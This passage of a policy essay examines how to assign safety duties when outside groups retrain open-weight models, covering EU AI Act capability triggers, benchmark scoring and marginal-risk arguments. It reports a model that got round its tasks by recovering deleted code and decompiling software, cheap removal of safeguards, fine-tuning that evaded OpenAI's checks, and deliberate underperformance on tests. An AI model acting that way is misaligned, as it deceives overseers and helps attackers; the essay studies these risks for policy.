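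Cursor, unlike Moonshot, could observe what the later training did to the model. It tested the model throughout the run and found that RL improved both its average attempt and the best of several attempts. This suggests that the training added some solutions the model could not previously reach, as well as making it more consistent. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that, during work on that model, Cursor's monitoring tools detected it finding ways around its tasks. In one case, the model worked out the format of a leftover file to recover code that Cursor had deleted for the exercise. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of someone else's software.

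The skills Cursor added are also useful to someone attacking a computer system. The Composer 2 report describes tests of code quality, obedience to instructions and responses to interruption, but no test of whether the model had become better at hacking. Cursor could have run one, since it had the chips, the engineers and isolated machines with controlled internet access. It also offers the Composer models through its own software, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw a version that causes trouble. Cursor was therefore a better party than Moonshot to test the abilities it had added, to reduce their risk and probably to pay for any harm they caused. Moonshot was still the right party to answer for K2.5 as published.

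### How many trainers there are

Most trainers have far less money than Cursor and are harder to find. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen on its site, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure of more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and its estimate that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, Qwen alone gains about 70,000 a year.

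These figures overstate the amount of training, because many derivatives are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced 146 derivatives to one IBM model. Of the 18 that came directly from IBM's model, only five were fine-tuned, and the rest were compressed copies. But the figures also omit models that companies keep private, as Cursor does, or publish elsewhere.

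The figures also don't show how many trainers a regulator could identify. One account may publish hundreds of models, and the account name doesn't have to be anyone's legal name. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model's purpose and limits. Hugging Face records a model's ancestry mainly through a label that the uploader fills in. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which develops a way to check that ancestry, treats the label as the most reliable evidence available.

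Researchers are working on ways to trace a model's lineage without relying on the uploader's honesty. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes one method and tests it on five families of seven or nine models each, all starting from models with at most 8 billion weights. Those tests are far smaller than the task of sorting 151,448 Qwen derivatives. Even a perfect family tree would show which base a model came from, but not who trained it.

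A regulator might not need to find everyone who does later training, since companies that train on Cursor's scale are easy to identify. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, obtained briefings and documents from Cursor's parent company, Anysphere. But Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, so a regulator relying on such announcements would have missed the connection.

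### Small runs and foreign trainers

A much smaller run can be dangerous if the model already has the ability. The House committees describe a new open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) that could build complete cyberattacks without help. They report that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour, $4,000 buys 2,000 GPU-hours, or about ten days on eight chips, and no regulator could expect to notice a run that small. In this case the releaser was in a good position to find the danger, because the model Zhipu published already had the hacking ability.

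The compute needed to add an ability depends on the starting model. Reasoning RL builds on a model's occasional successes, so the dangerous run that needs the least compute would probably start from a model that was already nearly dangerous. A releaser could look for such successes before publishing the model. A duty on trainers fits better where the trainer supplied most of the improvement, since that takes more compute and leaves more evidence.

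A trainer may also be in another country. Composer 2's base model came from China, its trainer, Cursor, was American, and the clusters that produced its practice answers were in the United States and Europe. Cursor sent those clusters updates of only a few gigabytes each through ordinary cloud storage. Congress could question Cursor because the company does business in the United States. Congress would have had much less power over a foreign group that did the same work and published the weights, and decentralised training could leave no single country with authority over the whole run.

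An attacker breached several large South Korean banks and financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a DeepSeek model inside an open-source hacking tool that developers in China had built. Williams and colleagues would count the tool's makers as downstream developers. If a South Korean law had put the duty on them, enforcing it would have depended on China's cooperation.

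### Hubs, cloud companies and hosted training

Trainers are scattered, but they often depend on a few large businesses. Some publish through model hubs such as Hugging Face, many rent chips from cloud companies, and some pay a hosted service to do part of the training. Williams and colleagues leave the duties of hubs and hosting companies to future research, though their examples from other industries suggest what some of those duties might be.

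A hub could apply something like the food-tracing rule by requiring every upload to name its base model, describe the later training and give a contact for questions. Buytaert would make distributors responsible for recording where a model came from and checking that nobody has tampered with the files. These duties would cost little and would help regulators after an incident. They would not show whether a model was dangerous, though, and a hub could hardly run specialist tests on 200 new Qwen derivatives a day. Dishonest uploaders could also lie or use another hub, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

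Hubs also display licences, which a releaser could use to require later trainers to run tests. But Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive as models pass from one developer to the next, sometimes in conflict with the original terms, so a testing requirement could disappear.

Cloud companies know who pays and how many chips each customer uses. The law could make them check customers' identities and report suspicious activity, as sellers of ingredients for explosives do. But the size of a training run alone would be a poor warning sign, because a rule strict enough to flag NousCoder's run would also flag a great deal of ordinary business. To tell whether a run teaches a model mathematics or hacking, the cloud company would have to inspect the training data, which many customers would regard as a trade secret.

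Hosted training services can see more of what a customer is training. Cursor trained Composer 2 on its own systems but used the American company Fireworks to generate the model's attempts at each task, and Fireworks received new weights after every step. Fireworks therefore had a working copy of the model as it improved and could have run standard safety tests on it, if its contract with Cursor allowed that. A law could require services to run such tests when a customer's model makes a large gain in a dangerous field. The services could also refuse customers who would not identify themselves.

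A determined trainer can also get around duties placed on hosted training services. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions without triggering the company's checks on the data or the model's answers. With open weights, the trainer doesn't need to deceive a provider, because it can rent or buy chips and run the training itself. Duties on hosted services would mainly reach companies that want convenience or need more computing power than they can easily manage themselves.

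### The burden on small groups

Most people who modify open models are doing something useful or harmless. Williams and colleagues note that they adapt models to fields such as medicine and finance, where the original developer lacks expertise, and that some improve safety or build defences against hackers. They warn that compliance costs would burden small groups most. Some would give up, others would ignore the law, and large companies would face less competition. Safety work might also get worse if the law required it of thousands of groups that lack the necessary skills.

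A full set of specialist tests for hacking and biological weapons might cost more than NousCoder's entire training run. A small group may also lack the information to test properly, because it doesn't know everything that went into the base model and may have damaged a safeguard without realising it.

Williams and colleagues suggest a lighter duty, under which the trainer would only have to show that its changes stayed within the limits the original developer had already found safe. This would work much like the rules for generic medicines and would save small groups most of the expense. But it requires the releaser to have tested the model thoroughly and published the results, which the review by Paskov and colleagues suggests is rare. Without those results, a small group would have to do the basic safety work itself or go without it, so the lighter duty would also require a substantial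 duty on releasers to test and publish.

Applying aviation's distinction between minor and major changes to models would spare many more people. Someone who only compresses a model could be exempt, while a student who fine-tunes one for a school project might just have to name the base model. A company like Cursor could afford full tests. The difficult case is a small security firm that uses RL to teach a model to find software flaws so that its clients can fix them. Its run might cost no more than NousCoder's, and its motives might be just as good, but a copy of the finished model could be very useful to a criminal. A rule based only on compute would exempt the firm, so the rule would also have to depend on what the model was trained to do.

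## The case for duties that start at a given capability

A security firm that teaches a model to find software flaws may use too little compute to cross any compute threshold. One answer is a capability trigger, a rule that starts duties when a model is shown to have a given ability, however little training that took.

### What compute counts miss

The argument for a capability trigger is that harm comes from what a model can do, which compute only approximates. Compute is a convenient measure, partly because a developer can't lower it by making a model underperform on a test. It worked tolerably while better models needed much larger training runs. But reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME problems fivefold for about 4% more compute. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, February 2025) listed reinforcement learning among the developments undermining compute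 thresholds, along with more efficient training and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concedes that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Its examples are a model's reach, scalability and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and do not include cheap further training.

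Compute counts can also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. That would help companies whose models are large but unremarkable. But it would do nothing about small RL runs, and it would exempt more of the base models those runs start from. A capability trigger could in principle deal with both problems, and a regulator could still use compute to decide which models to test first.

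### The route already in the EU AI Act

European law already has a concept for this. Article 51 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Passing the Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, so a model below the threshold can still qualify because of its capabilities.

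The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific advisory panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* makes clear that this power covers models not previously known to qualify, which could include one that turns out to be stronger than its releaser reported.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. The first few are the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A cheap RL run would barely change any of these. Some later criteria matter more here, including benchmark results and how readily the model learns new tasks. The second of these would let the European Commission consider what a base model could become as well as what it can do at release. The Commission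 can also update the criteria. Under Article 52, a company may ask it to reconsider a designation after six months but must give new reasons.

The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August, and *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as its first tool of choice. The scientific panel is also new to the work, and held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

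The Act also creates a practical obstacle because it does not specify which tests to use or what score is high enough. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Flexibility helps a regulator faced with a new training method, but a company deciding whether to publish a model would rather know in advance whether the model falls into that category.

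### Measuring high-impact capabilities

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published six studies by outside experts in 2025 to help fill such gaps. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest giving every model a single score and comparing it with that of a chosen reference model.

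Their basket has six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short tasks: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The other two, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning jobs. Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only part of each of these two to save money.

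To combine the results, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores along which models differ most. They treat that mix as a measure of general ability. Using the first four benchmarks and more than 30 models, they get

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

where each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, their example of a reference model, scores 0.99. A model at or above that would have high-impact capabilities. They leave the real choice of reference model to the regulator, and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would be a very low bar today.

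Developers would not have to run every test on most models. A developer would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if the model scored below 65%. Otherwise, it would run GPQA-diamond and MATH, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only models that passed would go on to the expensive tests. This is sensible for finished models but awkward for base models. If a base model scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, the developer could stop before testing its mathematics, which is where reasoning RL adds most.

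Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. As those models improve, the threshold rises and some models drop below it. That suits a law meant to single out the leading models, but not the argument that duties should depend on the harm a model could do. A model that can help someone attack a power company can still do so after a better model comes out. That argument requires a fixed threshold based on specific tasks, such as breaking into a defended network. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not propose one. They warn that coding benchmarks would reveal little about a model's biological abilities, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying systemic risk.

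### When a modified model counts as a new one

A regulator also has to decide when a retrained model needs a fresh assessment. Another JRC study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), starts from the view that no objective boundary exists. It proposes basing the decision partly on how much the model's behaviour has changed, and compares two direct ways to measure that change.

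The first uses a capability profile, a method that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, set out. Test questions carry labels showing how much of each ability they demand, and the pattern of right and wrong answers gives the model a level in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues then measure the distance between the old profile and the new one by adding up the changes, ignoring their direction:

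distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

If reasoning RL raises a model's reasoning by two levels and leaves the other three areas unchanged, the distance is 2. Training that raised all four areas by half a level would also give a distance of 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single change, which would give 2 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. That version seems better at spotting reasoning RL, but they prefer the sum because it takes every area into account and because successive changes in the same direction add up. Adding up is an advantage for a chain such as the one from Alibaba through DeepSeek to Agentica. Two steps of one level each total two levels, so a regulator that measures from the original release can catch a large gain made in small steps.

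Neither version distinguishes a gain from a loss. A model that became two levels worse at reasoning would also be at a distance of 2, so a legislature concerned with danger would have to count only increases. The four areas are also so broad that a model could become much better at hacking without moving far in any of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues say this method suits broad changes and would not flag a model that had improved at only a few tasks.

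Their other direct measure compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a statistic called CAPA, which runs from −1 to 1:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means that the models always make the same choice, and 0 means that they agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, the original model might get 40 right, and the retrained one might get those 40 and another 40. Both get the last 20 wrong, and they pick the same wrong answer on 10 of these. They agree on 50 of the 100 questions, so observed agreement is 0.50. By chance, they would both be right 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the time and make the same mistake 0.6 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.04 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.36. CAPA is therefore (0.50 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.14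 / 0.64, or about 0.22.

This is the simple version of the statistic. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, which anyone can compute when the weights are public. A regulator could also apply CAPA to questions about one dangerous field. But a low score doesn't mean that the new model is better. Two models that each got 40 questions right could score 0 because they got different ones right. A model can also become much more capable while few of its answers change, if it improves sharply on the hardest questions and answers the rest as before.

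Because such testing takes effort, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that a regulator could check more easily. These include the money and compute used for a modification, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. They found no established link between any of these and behaviour. Some training methods achieve more per unit of compute than others, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one. They propose experiments on the most common methods, in which researchers would train several models by different amounts and check whether the proxy predicts the change in capability.

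Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures. They regard choosing one as a policy decision and say that a regulator would need data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. They also do not examine when a modification turns an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one, which is the most important question for reasoning RL. Their definition of a modification covers only changes to the model itself and excludes better prompts, tools or sampling, so the higher token limit that raised NousCoder's score would not count.

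### One model under three versions of the rule

A capability trigger determines when a duty starts, but not who holds it. In an invented example, a company publishes a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a few months later an outside group applies reasoning RL using 4% as much compute. The duty starts at GPT-4o's capability level of 0.99, a threshold chosen only for illustration.

| Benchmark | As released | After RL |
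|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 68% | 74% |
| GPQA-diamond | 42% | 60% |
| MATH, hardest level | 50% | 90% |
| HumanEval | 80% | 90% |
| Combined score | 0.63 | 2.49 |

The model was below the capability threshold when the company published it and is well above it now. Half of the rise comes from mathematics. Total compute has grown only from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 3.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still far below the EU's compute threshold.

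Suppose the rule requires a company to test its model as released. The company scores the model at 0.63, publishes it and has no further duties. This version of the rule is the cheapest and most predictable, but it misses any capability that reinforcement learning adds later. It also rewards a company for publishing a base model and leaving the last, inexpensive stage of training to others.

Under a second version, the company must do its own RL run before release, within a stated budget, to test how far others could enhance the model. If its trial model reaches 1.8, the duty starts before the weights are public, and in practice it falls on the company because nobody else has the model yet. If the company uses a poor recipe and reaches only 0.9, the duty does not start, and the outside group's 2.49 is a surprise. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance the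 most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

A regulator could avoid the trial run by setting a lower line for open base models, but it would have to be much lower. RL added 1.86 to the invented model's score, so a line that allowed for the whole gain would be at −0.87. A model with 50% on MMLU-Pro, 35% on GPQA-diamond, 30% on MATH and 65% on HumanEval would be over it. The line would cover nearly all useful models, most of which would never become dangerous.

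The third version is to test each derivative. The duty starts when the outside group's model scores 2.49, whatever the original could do. This is the most accurate of the three because it measures the model people will use. But the score does not determine who must act. The legislature could give the duty to the group that did the training, which already has the model. It could instead require the original company to respond once someone reports the result, or require the hosting site to hold the model back until a specialist has tested it. In the EU, the one-third rule would not make the group the new provider after a 4% run, so a model could reach the threshold without anyone clearly having to perform the duties.

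The second and third versions work best together. Before publishing a model, the releaser would look for large capability gains that others could get with little further training, and a trainer would test the model again after making a substantial change.

### Missed abilities, worn-out benchmarks and late results

General benchmarks cost less than people might fear. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding or shortening any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. This is trivial for one large release, but running a single $1,000 benchmark on each of the roughly 70,000 Qwen derivatives that people add to Hugging Face each year would cost $70 million. A regulator would have to skip the compressed copies and screen the rest by some proxy, which is why the experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose matter. Specialist tests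 for hacking or biology cost even more, and the EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Tests can also miss abilities if the tester uses weak prompts, poor tools or too little time. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept fairly basic tools because they only want to rank models. A test for danger needs much more effort, since one determined user may find what the tester missed. A company could also make its model score poorly on purpose to avoid the duty. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a poor score would damage the company's reputation with customers. That deterrent is probably weaker for a base model, which buyers expect to improve themselves.

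Their other safeguard is better suited to open weights. If the regulator uses the methods the company claims to have used and gets a much higher score, the regulator's score should count. The regulator can test a published model without the company's permission. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the JRC are already testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones.

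Benchmarks can also become saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within a percentage point of the maximum score, and they thought HumanEval might have reached that stage by May 2025. They would replace saturated benchmarks at each six-monthly update and might keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Saturation is a serious problem for a line that depends on ranking the best models, because their scores are nearly the same. It matters less for a fixed line. If a test measures whether a model can break into a particular kind of network, the regulator needs to know only whether the model succeeded, not which of several successful models is best.

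Some trainers will never test their models, so a duty triggered by each derivative's capabilities depends on others to check, such as a hosting site that tests its most downloaded models. That would still miss privately held models. The rule avoids relying on the trainer's honesty only if it requires the original model's releaser to test for likely enhancements before publication.

That version is also the main reply to the complaint that results come too late. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Public weights cannot be recalled by then, but a late designation could still change what the company does with its next model and with any service it runs on the current one.

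## The case for judging a release only by the risk it adds

A capability trigger treats two equally capable models alike, even if the second came out a year later and gave nobody a new ability. Some people think that is unfair to the second company. If Alibaba had never published Qwen3-14B, Nous Research could have trained another open model of about the same quality, and the world would have been no safer. On this view, a releaser bears little responsibility for later gains when comparable weights are already public and anyone could improve them in the same way. It should answer only for the marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

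The releaser would still have to run tests, because it can't know that its model adds no risk without comparing it to what is already available. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, but accepts that a law could require outside evaluations before release.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

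Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for measuring marginal risk. One of their worked examples is the use of AI to search for software flaws automatically:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes.
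3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access than attackers to their own systems.
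6. State the assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model on pictures of a particular person, easily get around its safeguards and, in many cases, run it on a phone. Much of that added risk came from training that others did after release, so the method can account for capabilities added later if the analyst looks for them.

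Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call the studies wrong.

Their finding about software flaws is now out of date, because the kind of evidence that step four lacked in 2024 now exists. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 per release.

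### What the public gains from open weights

The six steps do not weigh risks against benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues say a company needs more than their method to decide on a release. They discuss the benefits of open models separately. Researchers can study how an open model works internally and repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Small companies can build products without paying to train a model from scratch, which would have cost about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 series. Defenders can also use open models, for instance to find flaws in their own software.

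Kapoor and colleagues attach caveats to several of these benefits. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Open models may increase competition among AI products but probably not among chipmakers. Developers of open models also see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes projects built with open models, including speech models for te reo Māori and a phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases offline. Neither project seems to need the most capable models, so a strict rule for releasing those would probably not affect either one. AI Frontiers argues for openness among the most capable models too. It warns that if the best models stay closed, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt.

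### How far open models lag

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The other is a simulated company network in which the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

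Two later estimates use different measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result from an index that Epoch AI, a research group, built from many hacking tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability and counts the days since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
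|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | General index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General index | 177 days |

The rows use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap in hacking has grown or shrunk since July. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

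Distance from the best closed model is also a poor measure of what an open release adds. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's average progress through the simulated network as 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, so by that comparison it added nothing. But GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, averaged 11 steps, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

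The comparison with open models is more relevant to a criminal. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers don't get the models in that state. Kapoor and colleagues would still want evidence that the safeguards work, because people do get around them.

The comparison should also include price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that gives attackers an existing ability at a fortieth of the price adds to the risk, though its test score would not show it.

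If releases were judged only by the risk they add, companies whose open models were the most capable when released would have the most to answer for. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Amazon could argue that Ergo gave attackers little they didn't already have. A company would therefore have a reason to wait for a rival to release first.

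### Comparing models after the same training

All these estimates describe models roughly as their developers published them. AISI says it made no special effort to get better performance from the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. A determined user could apply reasoning RL to a new model or to those already public. The fair baseline for a new release is therefore the best existing open model after the same training.

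The figures below are invented. They show the share of tasks that three models complete on a hacking test, before and after an outsider spends the same amount on RL for each one.

| Model | As published | After the same RL |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing open model | 40% | 60% |
| New model A | 42% | 80% |
| New model B | 55% | 63% |

On the published scores, model A adds 2 points and model B adds 15. A regulator that allowed a rise of 5 points would approve A and block B. After RL, A adds 20 points and B adds 3, so both decisions would be wrong. B's developer may have done most of the useful RL before release, while A may be a base model that RL can improve much more because of the text it was trained on.

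Comparing A's 80% with the existing model's 40% would also be wrong, because it would hold A's releaser responsible for a 40-point increase when anyone could already have gotten half of that increase by training the existing model.

The existing model with the highest published score may not be the right baseline. If another public model went from 35% to 70% with the same RL, A would add only ten points and B would add nothing. A careful releaser would therefore need to train several rivals' models as well as its own. At $202,000 each, the cost of R1-Zero's run, five runs would cost about $1 million. Having a body like AISI do the work once and publish the results for every releaser would be cheaper overall.

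Sometimes an outsider has already improved an open model beyond its developer's version. A new open model that scored 68% on LiveCodeBench would look like an advance on Z.ai's version of GLM-4.5-Air, but anyone could already download INTELLECT-3, which was built on GLM-4.5-Air and scores higher.

Cheap RL strengthens a releaser's defense if its model responds to training about as well as rival models do, because people could have made a similar gain without the release. If the model responds unusually well, cheap RL weakens that defense.

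### Many small steps

This standard can let risk build up over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 20% on a hacking test, and a rule lets each new model score up to five points above the best existing one. After twelve releases, the best model could score 80% without any company having broken the rule.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can pass a test of added risk by advancing at the same speed but releasing models in smaller steps. The problem grows with the number of developers, because ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month together add 10%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also describes how each model can appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

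RL can raise the baseline even when nobody releases a new model. If someone published a better RL recipe that took the existing model in the table from 60% to 70%, the next company could release a model that reached 75% after RL and claim to have added only five points, and no releaser would answer for the ten points the recipe added.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay used invented odds for a race to build an AI that could kill everyone. With two companies in the race, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. The third company adds less than three percentage points, so it can truthfully say that withdrawing would hardly help. But the other two could each say nearly the same, and the total risk would still be close to 90%.

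*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold every owner liable anyway. People who accept that result think a company should answer for taking part in a harm even if it didn't make things worse, which defenders of the marginal standard reject.

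Williams and colleagues also doubt that a second risky model adds as little risk as companies assume. Criminals may not know about the first model, may find it awkward to use, or may get further by combining the two. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, rise with the number of users. Their paper is mainly about companies that weaken safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, and they stress how hard it is to judge a competitor's model from outside. That problem is smaller with open weights, since anyone can download and test the rival model.

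### A fixed baseline

A regulator could stop the gradual rise by measuring every release against a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023. If it allowed a total rise of 15 points in the example that began at 20%, the fourth five-point step would break the rule. Özcan and colleagues favour something similar. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both used the comparison with existing models, which Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. They would make openness depend on demonstrated safety.

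A fixed limit on capability works badly once a public model has passed it. A company that held back an equally capable model would deny people its benefits while criminals went on using the public one. Hedlin (2026) makes this argument about countries in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If the United States gave up open models, Chinese ones would remain available and spread further. Hedlin wants the American government to pay for safer open models instead. These might win over ordinary users, though an attacker could still choose the less safe ones.

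The moving baseline gives a fair idea of what a single company's release changed, but a government needs the fixed baseline to see how much the total risk has grown and to decide when even a small further increase would be too much. It would then have to limit every releaser at once, including foreign ones.

### Using the lag to prepare

If dangerous abilities will reach the public anyway, the months before they do are valuable for preparing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The first model with a given ability is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so keeping the ability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would use the delay to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.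 *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats preparation as a complement to limits on the models themselves.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people will misuse AI but warns about the burden of strict controls. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could look for enriched uranium, while copies of a model's weights leave no comparable trace.

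This approach had an early test in October 2026, when a wave of critical flaws emerged in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, had leaked as open weights in April. Lambert expected more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of harm. After the flaws emerged, Lambert largely kept to the argument but was less sure that "fine" was the right word, and took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. Lee's Firefox result is less reassuring, because a lag of several months between open and closed models does not help users whose browsers don't yet have last week's fix.

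Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, and reasoning RL on hacking tasks might be such a technique. Defenders who relied on published scores would then think they had months left when an attacker could already train the ability into a model on a rented cluster. To plan properly, defenders need to know what current open models can do after such training.

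## What a releaser can find out before release

Defenders can plan only for abilities that somebody has measured or predicted. Until the weights are public, only the releaser and those it gives access to can do that work, so much of the argument about responsibility depends on what a careful releaser could learn before release.

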